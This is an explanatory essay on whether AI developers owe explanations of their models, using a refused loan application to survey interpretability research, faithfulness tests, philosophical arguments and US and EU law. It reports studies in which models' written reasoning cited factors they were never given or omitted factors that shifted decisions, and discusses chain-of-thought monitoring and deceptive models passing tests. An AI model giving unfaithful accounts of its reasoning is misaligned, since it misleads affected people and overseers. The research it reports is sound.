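# Whether AI developers must be able to explain their models, and how commercial incentives affect interpretability research

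## What it means to explain a model, and who is asked to do it

Explaining an artificial intelligence (AI) model means giving a true account of why it produced an output, in a form that the person asking can use. Companies sell models that draft contracts, write software and screen job and loan applications, but even the companies that train these models understand only part of how they work. Some critics say the companies owe the public an explanation and spend too little on interpretability research, which tries to find out how a model computes its outputs. Who, if anyone, must do this research depends a good deal on what kind of explanation the critics want.

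### What a trained model is

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, and a fixed procedure for doing arithmetic with them. The procedure converts text into numbers, passes them through many layers of multiplication and addition, and produces a probability for each word or piece of a word that might come next. Before training, the parameters are random and the output is gibberish. The developer's computers then feed in text, compare the model's prediction with the word that really came next, and adjust the parameters slightly to make that word more probable, repeating this an enormous number of times. Later rounds of training reward whole answers that people or automatic graders prefer.

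Engineers write the program that trains a model, but nobody writes the rules that the trained model follows. A conventional loan program might contain a line that refuses anyone whose debt payments exceed 43% of income. An auditor can read that line and ask the programmer why the limit is 43%. A language model that refuses the same people contains no such line, and its decisions depend on billions of numbers that no one chose individually. In his April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Dario Amodei describes these systems as "grown more than they are built", a phrase he borrows from Chris Olah, with whom he co-founded the AI developer Anthropic.

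The rules that researchers extract from models can be odd. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) describes a small network that learned to add numbers as on a clock face, where 9 plus 5 gives 2. Its method used Fourier transforms, the mathematics of waves, which researchers understood only in retrospect. The review also mentions image models that recognise a fish by the fingers of the fisherman holding it. These models reach the right answer for a useless reason, and a bank's customers face roughly the same risk.

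### A refused loan

Suppose a bank buys access to a language model to screen home loan applications. The bank's staff write the instructions sent to the model with each application and decide which facts about the applicant to include. When a woman applies, the model returns "deny" and gives credit history as the reason. A loan officer signs off, and the bank sends her a letter refusing the loan on that ground, but she wants to know why.

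The developer is the company that trained the model, and the deployer is the bank, which uses the model in its own decisions. The developer has the parameters and the training records but has never seen her file. The bank has her file and made the decision, but it usually cannot inspect the model's internals. This split is common. In *Hidden in the Reasons*, Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues (2026) report that 38% of mortgage lenders had adopted AI in 2024 and that 63% of the adopters relied on third-party systems. They leave open which party is accountable when a lender passes on the reasoning of someone else's model.

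Tomsett, Braines and colleagues (2018), in *Interpretable to Whom?*, argue that it makes little sense to ask whether a system is interpretable without saying to whom. In one of their examples, a loan applicant wants to know how to get a better risk score or challenge the decision. The lender may worry that an applicant who understands the system too well will game it. A financial regulator acts as an examiner and is interested in decisions about many applicants at once.

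### Four things that people call an explanation

The most ambitious kind of explanation is an account of the whole mechanism, covering what the parts of the network do, how they combine, and so how the model will treat applications it has not yet seen. This is the aim of mechanistic interpretability, the branch of the field that studies a model's internal parts and how they interact. Sharkey and colleagues set a practical standard, that one understands a network when one can use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to reach some other goal such as controlling it. With such an account, the applicant, or more realistically her lawyer, could establish whether the model treats her neighbourhood as a sign of risk, in her case and in everyone else's. The developer is best placed to supply the account because it holds the parameters, and it would also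 use the account most often, to find and repair faults. Nobody can yet give a complete account of this kind for a large commercial model.

Some deployers are trying to examine the internal workings of models themselves. Cesa and Cardona Castellanos (2026), in *Ariye Shater and Hariom Tatsat on AI explainability*, interviewed two quantitative analysts at Barclays about their method for monitoring AI with mechanistic interpretability. A bank can do this only with a model whose internal activity it can read, and a customer who uses a model over the internet normally sees only text. The bank could also avoid much of the difficulty by choosing a model that is interpretable by design, meaning one that people can follow without a second tool, such as a scorecard that adds points for income and subtracts them for debt. But according to *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026), a study of credit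 scoring, large combinations of decision trees outperform the simple models by a margin that lenders are unwilling to give up.

The applicant is asking for a narrower explanation, one that covers a single output and shows why the figures in their file led to a refusal. US law already requires lenders to state the "principal reasons" for turning someone down, but a stated reason is of little use unless the model's decision actually rested on it. Researchers call this property faithfulness. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) compares the usual tests for faithfulness and shows that it is harder to pin down than it sounds.

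Two of those tests are easy to apply to the loan. Suppose the applicant has heavy debts and a short job history, either of which would have been enough for a denial, and the model gives "deny" a probability of 95%. The bank cites only the debts as its reason.

- To test for *sufficiency*, an auditor keeps the cited facts, removes everything else and measures how far the probability falls. With the debts alone it is still 93%. The fall is 2 points, and a small fall counts in the explanation's favour.
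- To test for *comprehensiveness*, the auditor removes the cited facts and keeps the rest. The job history holds the probability at 92%. The fall is 3 points, and here a small fall counts against the explanation, because the model evidently did not depend on what the bank cited.

So the same explanation passes one test and fails the other. Shanklin and colleagues don't conclude that one of the tests must be broken, because they think "faithful" leaves several choices open, including exactly what claim about the model the explanation contains. In their view, whoever picks a test has to justify those choices based on the setting in which people will use the explanation.

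The gap between the two tests matters to a refused applicant. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar, 2026) describes a family applying for public housing in the United States whose assets exceed the limit and who also own a suitable home. Either fact alone disqualifies them. A language model, given the rules and asked to explain the refusal, named the assets but not the home. That reason is correct, but a family that reduced its assets and applied again would be refused because of the home. In six of the seven rule systems Arunkumar examined, when several reasons applied, citing only one of them almost never showed the applicant how to qualify. The true reasons could be computed exactly because those decisions came from written rules. When a language model makes the decision as well as explaining it, nobody has a list of the true reasons to check the explanation against.

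The bank can partly explain one output without the developer's help by changing something in the application and running it again. Agarwal and colleagues did this with 8,373 real mortgage applications that lenders had denied, all from areas with large Black, Hispanic or Asian populations. They gave each application to four language models twice, once as recorded and once with the neighbourhood figures of a mostly White area of similar income in the same metropolitan region. Everything about the applicant stayed the same. One model, Llama-3.1-8B, refused 54.7% of the applications from Hispanic areas of New York in their original form and 34.0% with the White area's figures. An experiment like this can show our applicant that her address counted against her, but not what inside the model made it count.

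The explanation that a model writes about itself costs the bank almost nothing. It may come before the answer, as a chain of thought (the reasoning text that many current models produce on the way to a reply), or after it, like the "credit history" in the bank's letter. This text explains the answer only if it matches what the model computed, and it does not always match. The applications in the experiment by Agarwal and colleagues contained no credit information, yet a model adapted for finance gave credit history as a reason in about half of its refusals in some areas. It did so more often when the neighbourhood was mostly Black. In Georgia, the share was 52.6%, against 45.9% when the same applicants were given a White area's figures. The four models were small and were given thinner files than a human underwriter would see, so the percentages may not carry over to a bank's own system,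 but an applicant's letter could still cite a credit history that the model was never given.

A model's written reasoning can also leave out factors that affected its decision. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, tested seven models on hiring, loan and university admission decisions. They found factors, including Spanish fluency and the formality of the writing, that shifted the outcome but did not appear in the reasoning as a justification. *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* warns that a fluent but groundless account of a credit decision is more persuasive than the correct one. Written reasoning is still useful for monitoring. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a joint paper by researchers from several laboratories and institutes, recommends reading it for signs that a model intends to misbehave, while acknowledging that some misbehaviour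 will be missed. OpenAI considers its models' reasoning generally readable today but expects that this may not last. A signal that is right most of the time can be enough for a developer watching for trouble, but not for an applicant who receives a single letter explaining a decision.

Documentation, finally, records how the developer built and tested the model, including where the training data came from, which uses the developer had in mind, and how often the model erred and on whom. Strictly speaking, it doesn't explain any output, and Tomsett and colleagues classify it under transparency rather than explainability. It is still relevant here because companies can provide it now and officials can check it. The applicant would learn from it whether anyone compared refusal rates across neighbourhoods before the bank began using the system, but nothing about her own file. The developer has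 to write the part about training, and the bank has to write the part about its instructions, its data and the loan officer's review. In US mortgage lending, the pressure has so far fallen on the deployer. Agarwal and colleagues note that Freddie Mac and Fannie Mae, the two government-backed companies that buy mortgages from lenders, now require lenders to document and oversee their AI systems. Amodei proposes a similar requirement for developers, who would have to disclose their safety practices, including how they use interpretability to test models before release.

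An explanation that helps one of these people may not help another. *Triadic Fusion of Cognitive, Functional, and Causal Dimensions for Explainable LLMs* (2025) pairs developers who are debugging a model with scores for how much each fragment of text contributed to the output. Those scores would mean nothing to a woman holding a refusal letter. The regulator probably needs the most. It wants documentation, and it wants to know whether the stated reasons actually determined the decisions across thousands of letters, possibly years later. Tomsett and colleagues point out that an examiner looking into a past decision needs either a stored explanation or a system that still responds as it did at the time. If the developer has since replaced the model, the bank may be unable to rerun the application.

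### Three sources of opacity

Some of these explanations are missing because a company withholds them, and others because they do not exist. In *How the Machine 'Thinks'* (2016), Jenna Burrell, who studies the social side of computing, describes three reasons machine learning systems can be opaque to the people they affect. A company may keep its methods secret from competitors or from people who might game them. The audience may lack expertise, since most people cannot read code or statistics. And the system may work with so many quantities at once that even an expert with full access cannot follow its reasoning in human terms.

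A company can end secrecy whenever it likes. If the bank is withholding the instructions it gave the model, it could send them to the applicant tomorrow. Lack of expertise takes longer to fix, but plainer letters, trained auditors and lawyers who know the subject can remedy it. A company cannot simply decide to remove the difficulty that comes from a model's scale. In the experiment on mortgage applications, all four models are open, with parameters that anyone can download, yet the researchers still had to run them 267,936 times to learn how they behaved. They leave to future work the question of why the models associate certain neighbourhoods with credit risk.

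Critics can reasonably blame a developer for choosing to hide its test results. They cannot blame a developer in the same way for being unable to say why its model wrote "credit history", unless it could have built something simpler or learned more by trying harder. The two sides disagree mainly about whether it could have.

### The dispute

Critics say developers under-invest in interpretability, meaning that they spend less on it than its total benefit to everyone would justify. This can be true even though, as *Behind the Curtain* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports, every leading laboratory now has a team whose job is to work out what its own AI is doing. The usual reply is that explanation is not yet feasible, however much developers spend. Amodei partly agrees with both sides. He urges Google DeepMind and OpenAI to put more resources into interpretability, but he thinks it is too early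 to require companies by law to examine their models in this way, since it is not clear what the law should tell them to do. Neither the criticism nor the reply settles whether developers have a duty to explain their models, or whether the applicant's claim is really against the bank that turned her down. Those questions need a separate argument, because a developer could be spending too little on research that it has no duty to do.

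## The moral case that developers owe explanations, and the case against

People who say developers owe the public an explanation may mean any of three duties, and an argument for one is often a poor argument for the others.

- A *duty to explain* means giving somebody a true account of why the model produced an output. The developer fulfils it only by succeeding.
- A *duty to investigate* means making a serious effort to find out how one's own model behaves and why. A developer can fulfil it and still learn very little.
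- A *duty to withhold* means not releasing a model that one does not understand. A developer can fulfil it without any research, simply by not selling the model.

A developer might study its model hard for ten years and still be unable to explain why it writes "deny" when a bank gives it a woman's loan application. The developer would have met a duty to investigate, but it would have no explanation to give her if the bank refused the loan. Whether its inability excuses it is a separate question. If it also has a duty to withhold models it cannot explain, it should not sell this one to banks at all.

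### What a refused applicant needs to know

In 2009 Washington, D.C. set out to improve its schools, where only 8% of eighth-graders were performing at grade level in maths. It began scoring teachers with a model called IMPACT and used the scores to help decide whom to fire. Mathematica Policy Research, the contractor that built the model, kept its workings private, and teachers could find nobody to tell them why they had lost their jobs. Sarah Bax, a maths teacher, asked how the city could justify judging people by a measure it could not explain. The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh takes up her question in *The Right to Explanation* (2022).

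1. People have a weighty interest in being able to speak up for themselves in the institutions that rule their lives. Vredenburgh calls this *informed self-advocacy*. It includes having a say in the rules, adapting to them, and getting mistakes corrected.
2. Opaque decisions threaten that interest, above all in institutions that people cannot realistically avoid.
3. Explanations protect the interest better than the alternatives do.
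4. Decision-makers can provide them at a cost that nobody could reasonably reject.

If all four premises hold, people have a right to an explanation, and whoever makes the decision has a duty to give one.

The third premise is the easiest to doubt. Vredenburgh herself describes Kyle Behm, who applied for a series of low-skill jobs in 2012 and 2013 without getting any. A friend told him that he had scored "red" on the employers' personality test. His father, a retired lawyer, filed a discrimination complaint based on that fact alone, without needing an explanation. Vredenburgh answers that most applicants do not have a lawyer for a father. Someone who learns that she was rejected for a job because of her credit score is unlikely to know that the employer took the score as a sign of trustworthiness, or that it is a doubtful sign. Without the employer's reason, she can't tell what to object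 to.

Karlan and Kugelberg (2025), in *No right to an explanation*, accept that an explanation is sometimes the only way to catch an unjustified decision, but they think such cases are too rare and scattered to support a right. Taylor (2023), in *Explanation and The Right to Explanation*, would judge automated decisions by their outcomes instead. For a regulator, refusal rates by neighbourhood are better evidence of discrimination than any single letter from the bank. But our loan applicant can't use those rates to decide whether to pay off her debts before she applies again, and the right is partly meant to let people adapt to the rules.

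Cordasco and Véliz (2026) dispute the premise about cost. An explanation helps people stand up for themselves only if it is accurate and they can check it independently. They argue that insisting on such explanations makes open-ended decisions worse, because nobody can fix the criteria for those decisions in advance. They conclude that self-advocacy alone cannot support a general right to explanation, although legality, fairness or trust may justify demanding one in particular settings. The objection is probably stronger for hiring a head teacher than for granting a loan, where the lender at least knows what it is trying to predict.

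Vredenburgh's right to explanation is also more modest than its name suggests. Decision-makers would describe, at a high level, the rules that connect facts about a person to the decision and say why those rules are appropriate, but they would not have to trace how the system processed any one person's file. They would also give general information about what tends to cause the outcome, such as what makes borrowers likely to repay. Finally, they would pay for experts whom people could consult for free, like the caseworkers who help people through a welfare system.

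She gives the example of an Australian government program that looked for welfare overpayments by spreading each person's annual income evenly over the year. A fruit picker who earned 26,000 dollars in half the year and nothing in the rest would appear to have earned 1,000 dollars every fortnight, including the fortnights when he was rightly claiming benefits. Once campaigners publicised the method, people could challenge their debt notices without knowing how the program had handled their own cases.

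That program had a simple rule that someone could publish, but a neural network does not, so Vredenburgh relies on techniques that build a simpler model to imitate the network and check that the two agree on new cases. Babic and Cohen (2024) doubt that this is good enough. They argue that for explainability to be a moral requirement, explanations should guide people's planning, reveal the actual reasons for a decision and support judgments such as blame, and that the prevailing methods often do none of these. An imitation that usually gives the same answer may give it for different reasons. Vredenburgh accepts that some systems will allow only abstract and somewhat inaccurate explanations. But when the stakes are high and the decision imposes a harm or denies an entitlement, she would forbid institutions from using a procedure so opaque that people have no chance to learn how to comply with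 it.

Vredenburgh places all of this on the decision-maker, which in our example is the bank. Grant, Behrends and Basl (2023), in *What we owe to decision-subjects*, also focus on decision-makers, arguing that they owe people proper consideration and that relying on an opaque system can violate that duty. On their view, the bank may wrong the applicant by how it reaches its decision, whatever it writes to her later. The developer's duty is indirect. Washington could not have answered Sarah Bax unless Mathematica let it, and similarly, a company that sells a loan-screening model probably owes the bank whatever the bank needs to answer its customers.

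### Whether people could pass the same test

A human loan officer might also struggle to say why one application felt wrong. Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, argue that critics hold machines to an unrealistically high standard because they overestimate how transparent people are. Judges give reasons, but publicity about a case can sway them without their knowing it, and a stated reason can hide the real one. People can also be satisfied by weak explanations. In a well-known 1978 experiment, people waiting for a photocopier were more willing to let someone push in if that person gave the empty reason "because I have to make copies".

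Zerilli and his co-authors object to demands to see the inner workings of a machine when nobody asks to see those of a judge, but they don't oppose a right to explanation. They would settle for the kind of reason that people give one another. For example, a car insurer could tell a driver that they would have paid the lowest rate if they had done less of their driving at night. Vredenburgh is closer to them on this than she first appears, since she wants explanations from human bureaucracies too. Her opening example is Kafka's *The Trial*, in which the opaque system consists entirely of officials.

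For the people who build a system, though, everyday reasons are often not enough. In 2018 a faulty sensor on a Boeing 737 Max indicated that the plane's nose was too high. The flight software pushed the nose down repeatedly, and all 189 people on Lion Air Flight 610 died. A pilot might say that the software "thought the nose was too high", which is true but incomplete. The engineers needed to know that the software relied on a single sensor, because they could change that. A developer can retrain a model, whereas a bank can't rewire a loan officer who has bad instincts, and that power seems to bring some responsibility to use it. This gives developers a reason to investigate their models, but a loan applicant would gain little from reading the results.

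Scale may be another difference, since one model can screen applicants for hundreds of lenders. Zerilli and colleagues reply that a supreme court's rulings also bind millions, and that the standard should depend on what is at stake, not on who decides. That seems right, but wide use of a single model raises the stakes. Vredenburgh notes that a personal explanation matters less where banks use different scoring models. By the same reasoning, it matters more where they all use the same one, because an applicant refused by one bank can expect the same answer from the next.

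### Whether creating a risk brings a duty to understand it

A different argument is that developers must understand their models because they create serious risks for other people. On this view, anyone who creates such a risk must keep it under control, and nobody can control what they do not understand.

Amodei, who runs Anthropic, comes close to saying this. In 2025 he wrote that AI systems equal to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" might arrive as early as 2026 or 2027, and that he considered it "basically unacceptable for humanity to be totally ignorant of how they work". This is weaker than it sounds as a statement of duty, because a company can learn very little about a model and no longer be totally ignorant of it. He is also speaking of humanity's ignorance, which university researchers could reduce as well as developers. And although he was very concerned about deploying such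 systems without better interpretability, he did not say that a company must stop selling models until it has it. Anthropic was selling its own at the time. He defends a duty to investigate, so a critic who quotes him in support of a duty to withhold models until they are better understood needs a further argument.

The first premise is hard to deny, but the philosopher Alex John London, who writes about medical ethics, rejects the second. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it relieved pain. They have used lithium to steady patients' moods for half a century and are still uncertain why it works. Evidence that these treatments work justifies using them, and London thinks careful testing can justify an opaque model in the same way.

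London adds that relying on explanations has sometimes killed people. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy to less drastic operations because of a plausible theory that removing as much tissue as possible would stop breast cancer from returning. A series of clinical trials eventually showed that the theory was false. London calls a blanket preference for simpler models "a lethal prejudice". If a transparent model is less accurate than an opaque one, choosing it harms the patients whose diagnoses it misses.

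The two sides draw opposite lessons from one famous case. Researchers trained a neural network to predict which pneumonia patients would die, and it ranked people with asthma as safer than average. They did die less often, because hospitals sent them straight to intensive care. A hospital that used the ranking to decide who could go home would have put them in great danger, and the researchers chose a less accurate model that they could read and correct. London replies that the network correctly predicted who dies under normal care, and that the mistake would have been using it to decide who could go home. London's remedy is to state exactly what a model is for and test it for that purpose.

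London is right about the remedy, but it can endanger patients. The network's handling of asthma would have looked correct when compared with past hospital records. To catch the problem, someone had to notice the pattern beforehand, or the hospital had to let the network allocate beds in a trial that put asthma patients at risk. So even someone who accepts his standard has a reason to look inside a model, because doing so can show what needs testing.

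Sayash Kapoor, an AI researcher at Princeton, objected in a 2025 interview with VentureBeat that interpretability is "neither necessary nor sufficient" for making models behave safely. Many of the most effective safety measures, such as filtering a model's answers before the user sees them, do not require anyone to examine its internals. He also warns of a "fallacy of inscrutability", the belief that people cannot responsibly use or regulate a system whose internals they do not fully understand.

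*Trust in AI* (2022) makes a similar argument about trust, using the example of heart patients who check their pulse after receiving a pacemaker and gradually learn to rely on the device. But the company that made the pacemaker knows how it works, which is part of the reason the patient does not need to. Aspirin is a better comparison for a language model, because for most of the drug's history even its manufacturers did not know how it worked.

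Even if Kapoor's formula is true, developers could still have a duty to do interpretability research. Seat belts are neither necessary nor sufficient for surviving a crash, yet carmakers ought to fit them because they are cheap and save many lives. A company owes the people it endangers every precaution that reduces the danger enough to be worth its cost. Whether interpretability research qualifies depends on what it adds to filters and tests.

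Amodei's best answer is that testers learn about a model mainly by watching what it does, and a deceptive model's behaviour misleads them. He compares relying on such tests to finding out whether someone is a terrorist by asking them. The comparison is a little unfair, since testers can also set traps, but it identifies a risk for which evidence from inside the model could be more useful than another round of tests.

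### Whether only the developer can look

Even if somebody ought to study a model's workings, it need not be the company that trained it. The usual argument for giving the developer this duty is that only the developer can do the work, since it has the parameters and training records and a bank using the model does not.

Being able to do something does not create a duty to do it. The only person in a village who reads Latin does not owe everyone a translation of the church inscriptions. An argument from access can settle who should investigate only after another argument, such as the one from risk, has shown that somebody must.

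Outsiders can sometimes investigate a model too. Anyone can study a model whose parameters are public, and Amodei urges academics and independent researchers to join in because much of the work does not need huge computing resources. When a model is closed, only the developer has access because it has chosen to keep others out. It could admit outside researchers on conditions that protect its secrets. Exclusive access therefore obliges a developer, at most, to investigate its model properly or let somebody else do so.

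In *Against Interpretability*, the philosopher Maya Krishnan (2020) raises a more basic doubt about whether we should be looking inside the model. She argues that "interpretability" has no precise meaning when applied to algorithms, and that people usually want it for some other purpose, such as justifying a decision or preventing discrimination. Treating interpretability as the goal hides any other ways to achieve those purposes. The experiment that gave mortgage applicants the neighbourhood figures of a Whiter area supports her argument, because it revealed unequal treatment without anyone examining the inside of a model.

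Krishnan also points out that a causal explanation is not a justification. Tracing a calculation through a network is like answering a question about one's reasons by describing which neurons fired. That is surely correct for the refused applicant. But a developer trying to repair a model does want the causal explanation, similarly to how a neurologist treating epilepsy wants to know which neurons fired.

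In a summary also called *Against Interpretability*, Pedeferri (2021) quotes Krishnan's concession that her paper "does not make a decisive case for the abandonment of the concepts". Krishnan's advice works well when the goal can be stated and progress towards it measured from outside the model, as with equal refusal rates. It works much less well for deception, because the doubt is whether the model's outward behaviour can be trusted. Some of the alternatives to interpretability also depend on the developer. An auditor who suspects that a model learned its prejudice from old lending decisions needs to know what was in the training data, and that information is in the developer's files rather than the model's neurons.

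### A diagnostic model that nobody can explain

Whether developers owe explanations is a hard question because a model nobody can explain can be more accurate than one people can follow. In an invented example, a model that checks photographs of the retina for diabetic eye disease missed 5 of every 100 cases in large trials, but nobody can say how it reaches its conclusions. The best model that doctors could follow step by step missed 12. Among 10,000 patients, 1,000 of whom have the disease, the second model would miss 70 more people, and some of them would lose their sight.

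A duty to withhold the opaque model looks indefensible here. IAPA's *Stop Gambling with Black Box and Explainable Models on High-Stakes Decisions* reports that the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin supports a narrower rule, which would allow an opaque model in a high-stakes decision only if no interpretable model is as accurate. Her rule would permit the retinal model. She also says that in all her work, including medicine, credit risk and computer vision, she has never found a case that needed a black box. If she is right, accuracy gaps like the one in this example are rare, and a developer that has not tried to build an interpretable model cannot claim that it needed an opaque one.

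The duty to explain shrinks but does not disappear. The patient needs to know how often the model is wrong, whether the trials included people like her, and what happens next. Knowing how the model works would not help her much. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, a review of the arguments on both sides, finds a compelling case against opaque systems that act autonomously but not against all medical AI that lacks explainability. That distinction makes sense for a model that detects retinal disease. If the model reports disease, an eye specialist can examine the eye herself, and a patient who doubts the result can ask for a second opinion.

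Nobody can check a refused loan in this way, because the applicant never receives the money and so never has the chance to repay it. A lender can count the approved loans that went bad, but it can't tell how many refused applicants would have repaid unless it lends to some applicants the model would refuse. London's standard of proof by trial is therefore a much stronger defense of the retinal model than of the bank's.

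Developers still have a full duty to investigate their models, though most of that work consists of trials. London himself would restrict each system to the tasks on which researchers have shown it to be accurate. He wants developers to test systems on data from varied settings and compare them with ordinary care before clinics adopt them, and he wants the checks to continue afterwards. The comparison with drugs is weakest on this last point, because an aspirin tablet is much the same in every pharmacy, but a clinic that buys a new camera changes the images the model receives. If accuracy then drops, somebody has to find out why, and examining the model's internals may be the quickest way. Even so, this doesn't require the developer to understand how the model works before selling it.

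### An agent whose uses nobody can list

An agent is a model that carries out tasks on its own with tools such as a web browser, an email account or a company's payment system. One customer may ask it to negotiate with suppliers, another to rewrite old software, and a third to deal with complaints. The developer cannot test these uses in advance because it does not know what customers will ask for.

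A clinical trial needs a defined task, a sample of cases that resemble the later ones, and an outcome to count. Suppose a developer tests an agent on 3,000 varied tasks and finds no serious failures. At the usual 95% confidence level, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 1 in 1,000. If customers then gave the agent a million tasks a day, about a thousand of them could go badly wrong. Even this estimate assumes that the tests resembled the customers' tasks and that the agent behaves the same way when nobody is testing it.

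London's argument does not excuse a developer that sells an agent for whatever its customers think of, because he would limit a system to the uses that researchers have validated. Aspirin is also a poor precedent for a general agent, because regulators approve drugs for particular conditions.

Kapoor offers a more promising defence by distinguishing a model's capability from its power, which depends on how people connect it to the real world. An agent can draft a payment and leave a person to send it, or write code that a separate program checks before it runs. Such limits contain a model without requiring anyone to understand it, which is probably good enough for many uses. But customers buy agents largely to avoid checking the work, and each check they remove makes the developer's ignorance matter more.

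Taken literally, a duty not to release what one does not understand would remove every large general-purpose model from the market, since nobody has a full account of any of them. Some people would welcome that, but the argument from risk does not require it, because partial knowledge, filters and limits on an agent's powers also reduce risk. The argument does support a narrower duty to withhold a particular power, such as moving money without supervision, for as long as the developer can neither test nor contain what the agent might do with it. Vredenburgh's rule about opaque procedures places a matching limit on deployers. A welfare office would break that rule if it let an agent cut off people's benefits for reasons those people could not discover, even if the agent made fewer mistakes than the staff.

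The duty to investigate is strongest in this case, where it does extend to the model's internal workings. Tests cannot cover every use, and a deceptive agent might pass them, so even incomplete evidence from inside the model would be worth having. Amodei hopes developers will have something like a medical scan that is likely to reveal a wide range of faults, to use alongside their other tests. How much effort the duty requires depends partly on how much such a scan could find.

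When a bank's agent makes a mistake, the customer mainly needs a record of what the agent did, on whose instructions and with what information, and the bank can keep one. But many people use agents directly, and the duty to explain then shifts to the developer. Suppose a landlord asks an agent to choose among forty prospective tenants and accepts its choice. The landlord is the deployer, but he has none of a bank's staff or records, and he doesn't know why the agent rejected the other thirty-nine. If one of them suspects that the agent sorted the applicants by surname, the developer may be the only party able to find out, so her claim against the developer is much more direct than that of the woman the bank turned down.

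## What the law requires to be explained, and by whom

In the United States and the European Union, the duty to explain a refused loan falls mainly on the lender. Companies that train models have other duties, mostly to document a model for business customers and to publish how they test it for dangerous behaviour. None of the main laws requires a developer to explain how its model computed a particular answer.

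### The reasons a US lender must give

Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, a lender has 30 days from receiving a complete application to tell the applicant its decision. An applicant who is refused is entitled to the specific principal reasons. The lender can't simply say that the applicant fell short of its internal standards or failed to reach a qualifying score.

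The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) writes the regulation and publishes an official interpretation of it. Its *Comment for 1002.9* requires that the reasons a lender gives "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". A lender may not leave out a principal reason because it looks odd, so if the age of the applicant's car counted heavily against her, the lender has to tell her. But the lender "need not describe how or why a factor adversely affected an applicant". It can write "length of residence" without adding that she had lived at her address too briefly.

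The interpretation also covers lenders that combine a scoring system with human judgment. The reasons given for a refusal must come from the stage the applicant failed. If the applicant fails at the scoring stage and the loan officer only signs off on the result, the officer cannot substitute their own reasons afterwards. If the score is borderline and the officer then decides against the applicant, the reasons must come from both the score and the officer's judgment.

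The CFPB's *Adverse action notification requirements in connection with credit decisions* (2022) addressed lenders whose models are so complex that they can't identify the reasons for a decision. It states that the duty is the same whatever technology a lender uses, and that failing to understand one's own methods is no defence. A lender therefore could not use an algorithm that left it unable to give accurate reasons. This is close to the duty to withhold that some critics want to place on developers, but it restricts only a lender's use of the model, not its sale.

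The bureau withdrew that circular in May 2025, together with dozens of other guidance documents. In its notice (Federal Register, 2025), the bureau said that it was cutting back enforcement and wanted to issue guidance only where it is necessary and reduces the burden on companies. It also said that much of the old guidance strayed from the statutes, but it did not say this about the circular, and it described the withdrawals as "not necessarily final". *CFPB Issues AI Underwriting Guidance On Adverse Action Notices* (Liput, 2026), a trade-press column, says that the bureau restated the position in a new circular in May 2026. The bureau has not confirmed that report, so relying on it would be unwise.

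Even without the circular, the statute, the regulation and the official interpretation still require specific and accurate reasons, and none of them makes an exception for complex models. But lenders no longer have a clear warning of how the federal regulator would treat an opaque model. A court could reach the bureau's 2022 conclusion from the text of the regulation alone, though a lender could now more easily argue that an approximate explanation is accurate enough.

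The bureau did change Regulation B itself in 2026, through a rule that took effect on 21 July. Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* explains that the rule removes the "effects test", under which a lending policy could be unlawful because of its unequal results even if nobody intended them. *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026) reports that the National Urban League and a Massachusetts group of community developers sued in October to overturn the changes. None of the three changes that Cooley lists affects the notice of reasons. The changes probably make the notice more important, because figures showing that a model refuses more people in Hispanic neighbourhoods now carry less weight under this regulation, so an applicant who suspects discrimination has more need of the lender's actual reasons.

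Regulators still take an interest in these letters. PYMNTS's *Fed’s AI Warning Puts Banks’ Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026) reports that the Federal Reserve has warned that rent and employment records can stand in for characteristics a lender is not allowed to consider. But NJTODAY.NEWS's *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants* (2026) describes a complaint by the campaign group Better Markets that the AI framework of another bank regulator, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, ignores the risk of algorithms denying credit without clear reasons.

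### The European right to an explanation

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" when a solely automated decision significantly affects them. Lawyers argued for years over whether this amounted to a right to an explanation, until a dispute about a phone contract settled the question.

An Austrian mobile operator refused a customer, known as CK, because the credit-scoring company Dun & Bradstreet Austria had assessed her as a poor risk. When she asked why, Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting", but the information it sent her suggested that her credit standing was very good. An expert appointed by a Vienna court thought CK should receive the mathematical formula, her value on each factor, and a list of other people's scores to check hers against.

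In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union confirmed that CK had a right to an explanation of how the automated system worked and of the result it reached. The company must describe "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data in plain language, even if the calculation is complex. A formula or a description of every step would not be enough, because an ordinary person could not follow it. The judges suggested that the Vienna court could accept an explanation of how far different personal data would have changed CK's result.

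They also limited the use of trade secrets as an excuse. If a company believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must give the information to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the company's interests against the applicant's and decides how much she may see. CK may therefore still not get the formula. Austria had a law that generally denied people access whenever it would compromise a business secret, and the judgment rules out such blanket exclusions.

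The GDPR places these duties on the *controller*, the organisation that decides why and how to use somebody's data. In CK's case, the scoring company was the controller that owed the explanation, not the phone operator that had turned her away. The Court had laid the basis for this in its 2023 SCHUFA judgment, when it ruled that a credit score can itself be the automated decision if the lender gives it a determining role. That ruling also makes it harder for a bank to avoid the rule by having someone sign whatever the model returns.

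The developer of a loan model is usually in a different position from Dun & Bradstreet, which gathered data about CK and sold an assessment of her. A developer that rents out a general-purpose model has no purpose of its own in judging the bank's customers. If the model runs on the developer's servers, the developer is more likely to be a *processor*, which handles the data on the bank's instructions. Article 28 of the GDPR requires the bank's contract to oblige a processor to help answer people's requests, "insofar as this is possible". The data protection authority can also demand any information from a processor that the authority needs for its work. These powers can make a developer hand over existing records, but the developer still cannot explain what it does not understand about the model.

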